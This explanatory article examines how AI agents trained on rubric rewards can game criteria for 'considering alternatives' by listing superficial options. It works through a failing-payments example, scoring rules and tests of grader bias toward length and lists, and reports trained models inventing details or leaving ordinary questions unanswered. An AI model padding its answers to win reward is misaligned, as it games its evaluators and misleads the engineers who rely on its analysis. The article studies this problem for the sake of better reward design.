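# How AI agents can game "considered alternatives" criteria by listing superficial options

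## What an alternatives criterion asks for and how an answer can fake it

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as running commands or changing settings, as well as writing text. Many of the decisions people hand to agents, such as how to repair a failing system, which supplier to use, or whether to delay a product, have no answer key. To test or train a model on such decisions, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria, usually weighted, that a grader uses to score each answer. The grader can be a person, but in training it is usually another language model, because training requires far more grading than people can do.

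An alternatives criterion is a rubric item that gives credit for considering options other than the one chosen. For example, a rubric might give three points out of thirty for "The response weighs alternatives before recommending an action". The criterion is sensible because people who take the first idea they think of often choose badly. But the grader sees only what the agent wrote. An agent can list six options in six lines without doing the work of weighing them, and a hurried grader may not notice.

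A serious rival is an option that a competent decision-maker could choose under plausible facts or priorities. A superficial option is infeasible, redundant, plainly worse than another, or named without analysis. An agent that fills its answer with superficial options is padding, which means adding material that raises the score without improving the decision or the answer. When training produces this habit, padding is a form of reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure stays flat or falls. The agent need not intend to deceive, because training makes high-scoring habits more common whether or not they improve the answer.

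### Why analysts look at the options and not only at the result

In 1968 the engineer Ronald Howard wrote that people should judge a decision by its process and the information available at the time, never by its outcome. The line appears in *The Clarity Test*, from SDG, the consulting firm he co-founded. Decision analysis, the discipline that grew up around Howard at Stanford University in the 1960s, starts from this principle. OR/MS Today's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), a tribute by four of his colleagues, traces the field's name to a seminar at General Electric, where someone asked whether his theory could help with a decision about nuclear waste.

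Luck is the main reason. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) gives the example of poker, where the right play is the one most likely to win, even at 51 percent. A player who makes that play every time will lose almost half the hands and still come out ahead. ELITE Leadership Institute's *What's a Good Decision?* (2016) describes another difficulty, which is that a manager sees only what followed from the chosen option. Nobody finds out how the rejected options would have gone, however long they wait.

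People judge decisions by their results anyway. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 undergraduates short medical cases and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but had an 8 percent risk of killing him. The students gave the decision a mean rating of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. The gap averaged 0.70 across seven such pairs. The sample is small, but the design probably understates the effect, because every student rated both versions and many remembered their first answer and repeated it.

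Baron and Hershey also allow an exception when an evaluator knows little about what the decision-maker knew. The result may then be the best evidence available, especially if decision-makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators. This exception is directly relevant to agents because a list of considered alternatives is the agent's own account of how it reached its decision, and a judgment of the process is only as reliable as that account.

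### The standard for good alternatives

Howard's scheme began with three parts, which SDG describes as the legs of a stool: what we want, what we can do (the alternatives) and what we know. Practitioners later expanded these into six links in a chain, which they called "decision quality": the framing of the problem, the alternatives, the values, the information, the reasoning and the commitment to act. The word "quality" comes from manufacturing. According to OR/MS Today, the idea owes much to Myron Tribus, a client at Xerox who had converted to total quality management and pressed the consultants about their own methods.

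A weak set of alternatives limits the quality of a decision, however good the rest of the work is, because nobody can choose an option they have not thought of. Spetzler, Winter and Meyer (2024), in *Closing the Decision Quality Gap*, describe a company that had spent thirty years on a way of extracting bitumen, a heavy form of oil, from deep underground. Its engineers kept proposing a demonstration site with its own refinery, and management kept refusing. When the company's decision board insisted on a fuller set of options, including modest ones, the analysis favoured using the new extraction method and paying others to refine the product, which the engineers had not wanted to consider. The story shows that the purpose of listing alternatives is to find options that could change the choice. It is an illustration and not a test, since Spetzler and colleagues are consultants describing their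 own product.

Their standard for a good alternative follows from that purpose. Most important here, it must be:

- feasible, meaning that someone can carry it out and that it lies within the decision-maker's control;
- different from the others in ways that matter, so that minor variations do not count;
- part of a set that covers the full range of possible choices, for which two options are seldom enough;
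- a reasonable contender. Spetzler and colleagues exclude "decoys", patently inferior options that someone adds to make another look good.

They also ask for options that are creative, compelling and manageable in number. Three are generally better than two, they write, and four are likely to be better than three, but 20 are not better than four, since somebody has to analyse each one. The McCombs School of Business, which teaches a course with the same firm, repeats the list but gives 15 as the excessive number. *Decision Quality* (Keelin, Schoemaker and Spetzler, 2019), a booklet for teaching young people, gives a shorter version and warns against too many options, too many minor variations, options that are not doable, and forgetting that doing nothing is also an alternative. On the technical side of the field, *Decision Analysis* (Howard, 1988) was already recommending a "strategy-generation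 table" to help find creative alternatives.

All of these sources come from one circle of people, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Management writers outside that circle have been more favourable to counting options. Garvin and Roberto (2001), in *What You Don’t Know About Making Decisions*, argue that groups that consider many alternatives analyse more thoughtfully and settle less quickly on the easy answer. They say a manager can usually check this by tracking the number of options under discussion, but they warn that a choice between going ahead and not going ahead counts as only one option.

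Their advice is reasonable for the setting they had in mind. In a meeting where nobody gains by listing more options, a long list probably reflects a long discussion. Paying people per option, or training a model on the number of options, weakens that link because it is easier to produce a long list without the discussion.

A strict grader can also go wrong by rejecting a good option because it looks outlandish. Spetzler and colleagues describe a planning team at a multinational that hid its most aggressive strategy for fear of ridicule. When the team did present it, senior executives asked for a proper evaluation, which put its value at four times that of any other option on the list. How an option sounds is a poor guide to whether it is superficial, which depends on the facts of the case.

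### A failing payments service

Suppose that many, but not all, payments at an online shop start failing a few minutes after engineers release a new version of the payments service. An agent investigates and recommends putting the previous version back.

The engineers have three serious alternatives. They could switch off the new feature and leave the rest of the release in place, which would be better if the release also contained an urgent security fix. They could move traffic to a backup payment provider, which would be right if the main provider were at fault and the timing were a coincidence. Or they could add capacity, which would help if a sale had brought in more customers than the servers could handle. Each would be the best choice under some plausible set of facts, so each is worth checking before anyone acts.

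Superficial options in the same situation come in five kinds.

| Kind | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasible | Nobody could do it in the time available or with the powers at hand | Rewrite the payments service tonight |
| Redundant | It is another option under a new name | Reinstall last week's version, listed beside undoing the release |
| Dominated | Another option matches or beats it in every respect that matters | Close the whole shop until Monday |
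| Straw version of a real rival | The option is sound, but the answer describes it with a needless flaw | Move all traffic to the backup provider permanently, without a single test payment |
| Named without analysis | The answer gives no reason for or against it | "Add capacity." |

The last row differs from the others because adding capacity is a good option, and the defect is in how the agent treated it. A grader could therefore recognise every serious alternative in an answer that weighed none of them. Straw versions are probably the hardest kind to catch, since they contain all the right words and even some analysis. The grader has to know that a competent engineer would send a few test payments first, and that doing so removes the objection to the option.

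Some cases are hard to judge. Switching off the feature and undoing the release both take the new code out of use, so a grader who knew nothing else might call them redundant. They differ only because a release contains more than one change, so undoing it removes the others too. Whether one option dominates another likewise depends on which considerations matter. Undoing the release is better than closing the shop, which loses sales that would have gone through. But if the fault is also charging customers twice, closing the shop for an hour may be the responsible choice.

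Now take three answers. All of them recommend undoing the release, and they differ only in what they say about alternatives.

**Answer A** analyses two of the serious alternatives but does not mention capacity. According to the answer, switching off the feature would be faster, but the error messages point to a part of the release that the switch does not control. Moving to the backup provider would restore payments if the main provider were down, but the main provider reports normal service, and the failures began right after the release.

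**Answer B** gives one line each to all three serious alternatives (switch off the feature, use the backup provider, add capacity) and to five hopeless ones (rewrite the service tonight, close the shop until Monday, ask customers to post cheques, build an in-house card network, replace every server).

**Answer C** lists six hopeless options and nothing else. They are Answer B's five, plus cancelling every order already placed.

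Answer A is the most useful to the engineer who has to approve the fix, because it gives two reasons that the engineer can check. But it leaves out capacity, which was the first thing to look at if the shop had launched a sale that afternoon. Answer B partly fills this gap, since an experienced engineer who reads "add capacity" may think to look at the traffic, but that engineer has to pick out the useful lines and then do all the analysis. Answer C gives the engineer nothing useful, but it lists more alternatives than Answer A, so a grader who looks only for their presence or number has no reason to mark it down.

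### How a rubric becomes a reward

A poor criterion used in training shapes how a model writes from then on, whereas in a one-off test it gives one misleading score.

The first is grading. Wolfe's survey *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes a typical method called Rubrics as Rewards. Working from an expert's reference answer, a language model writes a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each training question. Each criterion has a label such as "essential", "important" or "optional", which stands for a numerical weight. A second language model, the grader, then decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

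Next comes aggregation, the rule that turns the separate verdicts into one score. In the explicit form, a program adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer met and normalises the sum. If $v_j$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it does not, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion, a simple version is

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

In the implicit form, the grader receives all the criteria and weights at once and chooses an overall score itself. Wolfe notes that the explicit form gives more control over each criterion but needs tuning and can be fragile. In either form, the model in training receives a single number, which doesn't show whether points came from a correct diagnosis or from a list of alternatives.

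The last step is the update. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce what earned a high reward, and in a common variant "high" means high for that question. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, set out the formula. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, the grader scores them all, and each answer receives an "advantage":

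$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(\mathbf{R})}{\text{std}(\mathbf{R})},$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\mathbf{R}$ is the set of rewards in the group and std is their standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. Two further terms keep each step small and hold the model near its starting point.

Because the formula divides by the group's standard deviation, a small difference in reward can produce as large an advantage as a big one. Suppose three answers have a reward of 0.60 and a fourth has 0.90. The fourth gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. If the fourth had scored 0.62 instead, the advantages would be the same. So if four answers diagnose the payments fault equally well, and one earns slightly more credit for naming more options, training pushes towards that answer as hard as if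 it had been far better. In most groups, other differences will widen the spread and dilute the effect. It should be strongest late in training, when a model already does the main task well and its answers differ mostly in minor details.

An alternatives criterion gives credit for how an agent reached its decision, and developers already train agents with rewards of this kind. Fan and colleagues trained an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward for a correct final answer plus 0.3 times a quality score, between 0 and 1, that another model gives the agent's working. A wrong answer can therefore earn some reward for good reasoning. Compared with training on correctness alone, this reward raised the agent's accuracy from 34.0 to 36.9 percent on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and from 32 to 41 percent on xbench, a search test. However, the score on GAIA's middle level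 of difficulty fell from 36.5 to 30.8.

Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, apply rubrics to the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. The model proposes its own criteria, such as "avoid tangential explorations", and a separate verifier checks whether the working meets them. On mathematics problems, this did better than rewarding correct answers alone. A criterion counts only if, across several attempts at the same problem, some attempts meet it and others do not, and meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with getting the right answer.

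That filter would be a good defence against padding, because it would drop the criterion if listing more options did nothing for the quality of decisions. But the filter needs right answers to correlate with, and the payments failure, unlike a mathematics problem, has none. Once the engineers undo the release, nobody learns what the backup provider would have done. Decision analysts began looking at process because rejected options leave no results, but without those results, the simplest check on whether a process criterion is useful is also unavailable.

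That leaves the grader's judgment and the wording of the criterion. Wolfe argues that detailed rubrics reduce the risk of reward hacking by making grading more reliable, but grants that model graders have known biases, such as favoring longer answers. Detail helps when it describes what the developer wants. The criterion "considers at least three alternatives" is more detailed than "decides well", but it is far easier to satisfy with Answer C.

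### Thin direct evidence

No one appears to have published an experiment in which an agent was trained with an alternatives criterion in its rubric and the superficial options in its answers were then counted. Fan and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues rewarded reasoning, but neither group tested an alternatives criterion. The claim that such a criterion leads agents to pad their answers is therefore an inference from related evidence.

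Some of that evidence is arithmetic, since anyone with the scoring rule can calculate how many points another option adds. Researchers have also added length, lists or weak material to answers and measured how graders' scores changed. This shows whether padding would raise a score, but not whether a model would learn to pad. Training experiments show that models do learn to pad, though with rewards other than this one. Companies and public agencies have long required people to list alternatives, or scored them on it, and there are records of how people responded. However, people know when they are filling in a form, while a model can develop the habit in training without any such awareness. The evidence on remedies is also indirect, because the researchers who changed how rubric points add up, or who graded the relevance of individual items, were mostly studying other tasks.

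## What one more option earns under different scoring rules

A developer can calculate how much a scoring rule rewards padding before training anything. The three answers to the payments failure show this. Answer A analyses two of the three serious rivals and leaves out capacity. Answer B gives one line each to all three rivals and to five hopeless options. Answer C gives one line each to six hopeless options.

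### Rules that look only at which options appear

The crudest rule pays one point per option, so A earns 2, B earns 8 and C earns 6. A comes last even though it helps the engineer most, and C could overtake B by listing three more options. Few developers would write such a rule on purpose, but a grader who gives more credit for longer lists is applying it.

Recall is the share of the serious rivals that an answer lists. It needs a reference list, which somebody has to draw up for each question. A scores 2/3 (0.67), B scores 3/3 (1) and C scores 0. Recall therefore gives C no credit, but it doesn't penalize B for its five hopeless options. An agent unsure what is on the reference list gets the best score by naming everything it can think of. Similarly, the agent in *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), which learned to use chemistry software under a recall-only reward, ended up calling every tool.

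Many rubrics already work this way. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Eat Your Precision* that the usual reward, the weighted share of criteria an answer meets, is a form of recall. It measures how much of the wanted content is present and subtracts nothing for other content unless a criterion covers the fault. In RubricHub, a widely used training set, about 90 percent of the criteria require something to be present and under 9 percent require something to be absent.

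Precision is the share of an answer's listed options that are serious rivals: 2/2 for A, 3/8 for B and 0/6 for C. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, also write it in terms of counts:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2s}{2s+h+m},$$

where, for a list of alternatives, $s$ is the number of serious rivals listed, $h$ the number of other options listed and $m$ the number of serious rivals missed. A scores 4/(4+0+1) = 0.80, B scores 6/(6+5+0) = 0.55 and C scores 0. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers. An ordinary average of precision and recall would have given B 0.69.

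Under F1, adding an option can raise or lower the score. Let $n$ be the number of options in the answer plus the number on the reference list, so that F1 is $2s/n$. An extra option with a chance $q$ of being on the reference list changes the expected score to $2(s+q)/(n+1)$. This is higher than the current score when $q$ is greater than $s/n$, half the current F1. Lipton and colleagues prove that the same threshold holds for classifiers, programs that decide which labels apply to an item. Because the threshold is lower for weaker answers, they can gain from adding more doubtful options. Answer A gains from another option only if its chance of being on the list is above 0.40, while the threshold for Answer B is 0.27.

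An agent that can't tell serious options from hopeless ones maximises its expected F1 by listing all of them. Suppose that 3 of 30 conceivable options are serious and the agent picks blindly. Listing one option gives an expected F1 of 0.05, listing ten gives 0.15 and listing all thirty gives 0.18. These scores are poor, but training compares answers to the same question with each other, so if the options in every answer were picked blindly, the longest answer will tend to score highest. Lipton and colleagues describe a version of this problem in medical indexing, with 26,853 possible subject labels. When a program has lost the clues that point to a rare label, it can maximise one common variant of F1 by applying that label often.

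F1 also doesn't measure what an answer says about its options. An answer that named the three serious rivals and said nothing more would score 1, well above Answer A. And a good option that is missing from the reference list lowers the score of any answer that includes it.

### Rules that grade the analysis of each option

Suppose the grader now scores what an answer says about each option from 0 to 1, giving A's two options 0.9 and 0.8 and every one-line option in B and C 0.2. A score of 0.2 is generous for asking customers to post cheques, but a grader who gives partial credit for any sensible remark could easily award it.

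If the rule adds up the marks, A earns 1.7, B earns 1.6 and C earns 1.2. A ninth shallow option would raise B to 1.8, ahead of A. Stricter marking only increases the number of options B needs. At 0.1 per shallow option, B needs eighteen to beat A, which a language model can write as easily as nine.

Taking the mean of the option scores removes the reward for length. A scores 0.85, B and C score 0.2, and adding a shallow option to A would lower its score to 0.63. But a useful addition can also lower the mean. If A also analysed capacity and scored 0.7 for it, its mean would fall to 0.80, although the engineer would have a better answer. An answer that discussed only the feature switch, at 0.9, would beat A. An agent scored by the mean therefore does best by discussing only the alternative that is easiest to write about.

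Adding up only the best two marks avoids both faults. A earns 1.7, and B and C earn 0.4 each. Adding seven shallow lines to A doesn't change its score, but neither does adding a careful analysis of capacity that earns a mark of 0.7, so the agent has no reason to look for a third rival.

Best-two scoring also depends on consistent marking. Suppose the grader mistakenly gives a shallow option 0.9 one time in ten. Two shallow options then earn 0.54 on average, while nine earn about 0.99, because a longer list gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. Answer A already has high marks and would gain almost nothing by adding shallow options, so the incentive to pad is strongest for agents that can't yet analyse options well.

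| Rule | A | B | C | Cheapest way to score higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 2 | 8 | 6 | Name anything |
| Recall | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | Name everything that might be on the reference list |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0 | Name the likely rivals and skip the analysis |
| Sum of marks | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 | Add shallow lines |
| Mean mark | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Discuss only the easiest rival |
| Best two marks | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Stop after two |

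### The condition for padding to pay

Let $p$ be the chance that the grader credits a weak option, $v$ the points it then earns, $f$ the expected penalty for including it and $c$ the cost of writing it, measured in the same points. Padding pays when

$$pv > f + c.$$

In reinforcement learning, $c$ is often close to zero, because a model does not get tired and another line doesn't reduce its reward unless the developer penalizes length or the answer reaches a limit. If options that earn no credit aren't penalized either, any chance of credit makes another option worth adding.

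A penalty for rejected options helps only if the grader mostly rejects weak ones. Suppose an option earns one point when the grader accepts it and loses one when the grader rejects it. A weak option that the grader accepts 30 percent of the time earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so padding lowers the agent's score. But graders also reject some serious alternatives by mistake. A serious alternative that is rejected 30 percent of the time earns 0.4 points on average, but if the developer raises the penalty to three points, it earns −0.2. The agent then learns to leave out serious alternatives as well.

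A gentler design penalizes the agent only when it exceeds an allowance. *RecaLLM* (2026) trains a model to copy relevant passages from a long text as it works. The model may copy two passages without penalty for a simple lookup, and four for questions that draw on several passages. Beyond that and a small further margin, the reward halves with each fixed step of excess. A similar allowance for alternatives would protect a genuine fourth option, but it would also let the agent list the first few weak ones without penalty.

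The condition treats a large, rare fine and a small, frequent one as equivalent if they give the same $f$, but they may affect training differently. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small models on a weak grader's scores. A stronger grader checked a random share of the answers and fined those that the weak one had clearly overrated. When it checked 2 percent of answers and the fine was 50, judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 67.2 percent of the time, hardly more than the 66.6 percent with no checks. When it checked 20 percent and the fine was 5, they preferred them 71.4 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that a few very large fines dominated the updates in the first case. The stronger grader also had to check ten times as many answers in the second case, so the result is a poor guide for a developer with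 a fixed grading budget.

### Writing an option is cheaper than checking it

A model can write "move all traffic to the backup provider permanently" in about a second. A grader needs enough engineering knowledge to spot the missing test payments in order to mark that line properly. The grader must also compare each option with the others to tell whether it is redundant or dominated, which takes one comparison for two options and 28 for eight.

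Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that connecting one more tool to an agent takes a fixed amount of engineering, but testing how it works with every existing tool takes more effort each time. For lists of options, the checking effort probably grows more slowly, since a grader can dismiss many pairs at a glance.

Graders seem to find it hard to judge whether part of an answer is necessary. Ryu and colleagues tested five candidate graders on 40 medical answers against the majority verdict of three leading models. The grader they chose had a correlation of 0.72 with those verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion, but only 0.53 on whether a statement was necessary. None of the five exceeded 0.58 on necessity. Deciding whether an answer needed its fifth option is closer to judging necessity than to checking a criterion, such as whether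 "add capacity" appears in the answer.

### Why "at least three" invites exactly three

Under a yes/no criterion such as "considers at least three alternatives", an answer gets no credit for its first two options, full credit once it adds a third, and nothing more for a fourth. If the grader counts any option that the answer names, three short lines are the easiest way to get full marks. Once every answer in a training group has its three lines, they all score the same on this criterion, so it creates no pressure for better options.

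A stricter grader gives the agent a reason to list more options than the criterion requires. If the criterion requires three and each option has an independent 80 percent chance of counting, listing three satisfies it 51 percent of the time, listing four 82 percent and listing five 94 percent. The extra options improve the odds even if the agent never considered them.

Tax records show a similar response to thresholds, with reported incomes clustering where the tax rate changes. Wang, Du and colleagues looked for the same pattern in training. In one set-up, an answer was checked if one grader scored it higher than another by more than a fixed amount. Answers just below that limit were 3.7 percent more common than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1 percent under random checks. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 7.6 points, so this is a hint at best. The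 result also concerns a limit to stay under, not a minimum to reach such as "at least three" options.

### Measures that become targets

In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised a shorter version of Goodhart's law in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Garvin and Roberto advise managers to track the number of options under discussion. Under Goodhart's law, that number should become a less reliable sign once somebody gains by raising it, though the law doesn't predict what people will do instead.

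*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a model from labour economics in which a worker's job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. Paying for the measurable parts raises effort on them and, because the worker's attention is limited, reduces effort on the rest. Critics of test-based pay for teachers feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and writing in favour of basic skills. Factory workers on piece rates may produce more goods of lower quality, or neglect the machines they share. Because options are easy to count but their analysis is hard to judge, rewarding an AI agent for the number of options should produce longer lists and thinner analysis.

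In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a home contractor, the homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care the contractor takes. If the job is worthless without care, and the contractor will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, the best contract is a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality. By analogy, a developer who cannot grade the analysis of alternatives may do better to drop the criterion than to reward the number of options listed. The analogy holds only if the model already weighs alternatives without a reward for it, and if training on the rest of the rubric doesn't weaken that habit. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a bonus is easier to justify when effort on one part of the job makes the other part easier. Rewarding a model for listing options is therefore easier to justify if writing down an option makes the model more likely to think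 it through.

Wang and Huang apply this model to AI. In their version, an agent gives each aspect of quality a weight that mixes its true importance $w$ with the reward $r$ that the grader pays for it:

$$\tilde{w} = \lambda r + (1-\lambda)w,$$

where $\lambda$ is the degree to which the grader's rewards drive the agent's behaviour. If the grader ignores an aspect, only $(1-\lambda)w$ is left. Suppose that analysing options is four times as important as naming them ($w$ = 4 and 1), that the rubric pays 3 for naming and nothing for analysis, and that $\lambda$ is 0.8. Naming gets a weight of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 and analysis gets 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Analysis should have counted four times as much as naming, and now counts less than a third as much.

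They argue that judging the whole answer at once does not solve the grader's problem, because a single score compresses many aspects into one number. This is the weakest part of their argument, because the developer's own objective in their model is also a single number, a weighted sum of the aspects. An overall score that weighted the aspects correctly would cause no distortion, so the difficulty is in judging the analysis at all.

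Experiments with AI graders fit the general prediction. Wang, Du and colleagues trained models on the scores of two graders, neither of which could verify facts. One rewarded confident detail. Models trained on it invented details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97 to 100 percent of tests, up from 83 and 95 percent before training. The other rewarded displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. Models trained on it invented details in only 17 and 30 percent of tests, but left 67 and 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Neither grader punished or rewarded agreement with a user's wrong suggestion, and such agreement did not increase. By the same reasoning, a grader that only fails to penalize hopeless alternatives should do less damage than one that rewards them.

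### When a bad score counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the idea a formal definition. Take a true reward and a proxy, the measure that stands in for it. The pair is hackable if there are two policies (ways of behaving), $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi'),$$

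where $J$ is the reward that a policy earns on average. One reversal is enough. Counting options is hackable because A is more useful than C and scores lower. F1 is hackable because A is more useful than three bare names. Best-two scoring comes off better, since adding hopeless lines to A produces a tie, and ties don't matter under the definition. But it ranks A above an answer that analyses all three rivals at 0.8 each, by 1.7 to 1.6, and many engineers would prefer the fuller answer.

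The paper's example of a cleaning robot illustrates what a proxy can safely leave out. Suppose three rooms matter equally. A reward for cleaning two of them never reverses the true order of outcomes, but a reward for cleaning only the attic does, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Roughly, the things a proxy omits must not be worth more in total than any single thing it includes. A count of alternatives fails this test badly because it omits the analysis, which provides most of the list's value.

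Nearly every practical rubric is hackable, however. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can adopt any policy, including random mixtures of actions, a proxy that never conflicts with the true reward must either rank all policies as the true reward does or be constant. They stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test, which starts from a base policy such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulation. A sensible proxy correlates with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. This test is too lenient for padding, because an agent could learn to pad every decision with hopeless alternatives and still pass if its decisions improved slightly for other reasons. Something similar happened in the experiments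 by Wang, Du and colleagues, where quality improved overall even though 41 to 66 percent of the rise in the weak grader's scores was not matched by better quality.

### When a long list is honest search

An agent that lists eight options may have searched thoroughly. An extra option is worth showing to a decision-maker when the chance that it turns out best, times the gain if it does, outweighs the time and effort of considering it. This is the padding condition with real benefits in place of points, and a long list sometimes satisfies it.

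Answer A can be short because the payment failures began right after the release. If they had no clear starting point and the error messages didn't suggest a cause, eight possible causes with a one-minute check for each would help the engineer more than two polished arguments. Breadth also helps when the reader knows things the agent doesn't, such as that a flash sale has just begun, or when the reference list is likely to be incomplete. For example, a precision rule might have counted the aggressive strategy in Spetzler and colleagues' story as a hopeless option.

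A developer can build a preference for breadth into the score. The F-beta score generalises F1 by giving recall more weight when $\beta$ is above 1:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2 P + R}.$$

With $\beta = 2$, Answer A scores 0.71 and Answer B scores 0.75, so Answer B now ranks higher. An option is worth adding to Answer A if it has more than about a 14 percent chance of being on the reference list, down from 40 percent. That lower threshold may be right for an emergency in which missing a cause would do serious harm and a wasted check takes a minute. For a routine decision that somebody has to read and approve, it rewards cluttering the answer with unlikely options.

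In training, the number of answers a model learns to give is sensitive to how the reward is weighted. *A²Search* (2025) trains a model on questions that can have several valid answers, using a reward with a fixed part and a part that depends on F1. With 80 percent of the weight on F1, the model settled on about one answer per question. With 20 percent, the number of answers kept rising, and with 40 percent it levelled off at a moderate number. More than half of the training questions had only one valid answer, which further encouraged the model to give just one. Similarly, an agent trained mostly on decisions with one serious alternative would probably learn to list one even when there are four.

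The quality of the later options is a better sign of honest search than the length of the list. If the eighth option is about as likely to be a serious rival as the second, the search was still productive when it stopped. Answer B contains three serious rivals, and the options after them are of no use. The agent also doesn't have to show everything it considered. Spetzler and colleagues' warning against long lists is meant for people, who must analyse each option themselves. An agent that can test options with little effort could test 20 and give the engineer only the ones that pass.

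## Tests of graders: how length, lists and weak options change a score

Padding raises a score only if graders give credit for weak material, and a rubric's wording doesn't show how often they will. Researchers have measured this by editing an answer without improving it and checking whether a grader then rates it higher. In most of these tests the grader compares two whole answers, and none of those below uses an alternatives criterion. They show how graders react to features of a padded list of options, such as extra length, list formatting, vague claims and signs of careful thought.

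### Repeating a list in other words

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test they called the "repetitive list" attack. They picked 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding any information. They then put the rephrased list before the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten. A grader failed if it preferred the new answer to the old one.

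Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3 percent), while GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7 percent). All three called a tie when the two answers were identical, so the weaker graders could recognise exact copies but usually missed repetition in new words.

Of the tests in this section, this one most closely resembles padding a plan with redundant options, such as reinstalling last week's version of the payments service when undoing the release is already on the list. The reworded sentences were probably easier to spot than redundant repairs would be, because seeing that two repairs amount to the same thing takes some engineering knowledge. The attack also lengthened both the answer and its list, so the failure rates don't show which change influenced the graders.

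### Extra length

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested length separately, using 50 pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. A fair grader should have called every pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the grader preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. A score of 0 means no overall preference, and 1 means the grader always preferred the longer answer.

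Three of the five graders favoured the longer answers: Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24). GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answers (−0.12), though by a margin of only six in 50 pairs. Soumik also cut some answers short so that the longer version was more complete, and all five graders preferred the complete answer in 88 to 100 percent of those pairs. The three graders that favoured length therefore detected missing content, but they also rewarded extra words that added nothing.

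A grader's preference matters more when it makes the grader choose the worse answer than when it decides between equally good ones. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured this in pairs where people had said which answer was better. They rewrote the worse answer to be wordier and the better one to be less wordy, and used a strong model to discard pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better. The share of a grader's correct verdicts that became wrong ranged from 11 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 74 percent for Auto-J-13B, an older model trained specifically to grade. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, also switched to wrong verdicts, in 23 percent of cases for DeepSeek-R1 and 31 percent for o4-mini.

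Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, reached a much more reassuring result. They had 21 graders compare unedited answers, and the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every grader. They conclude that length bias is now a much smaller practical concern, though they warn that they used only one grading prompt. All five of Soumik's graders were among the 21, so the two sets of results can be compared directly.

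| Grader | Preference for padded answers (Soumik) | Correlation of length with verdict (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for markdown formatting (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 | +0.68 |

The correlation does not distinguish the graders that scored padded answers higher from those that didn't. Unedited answers differ in many ways besides length. If the longer ones also contain more mistakes, for example, the mistakes can lower their scores enough to hide a bias toward padding. The edited pairs are therefore better evidence of whether padding would raise a score.

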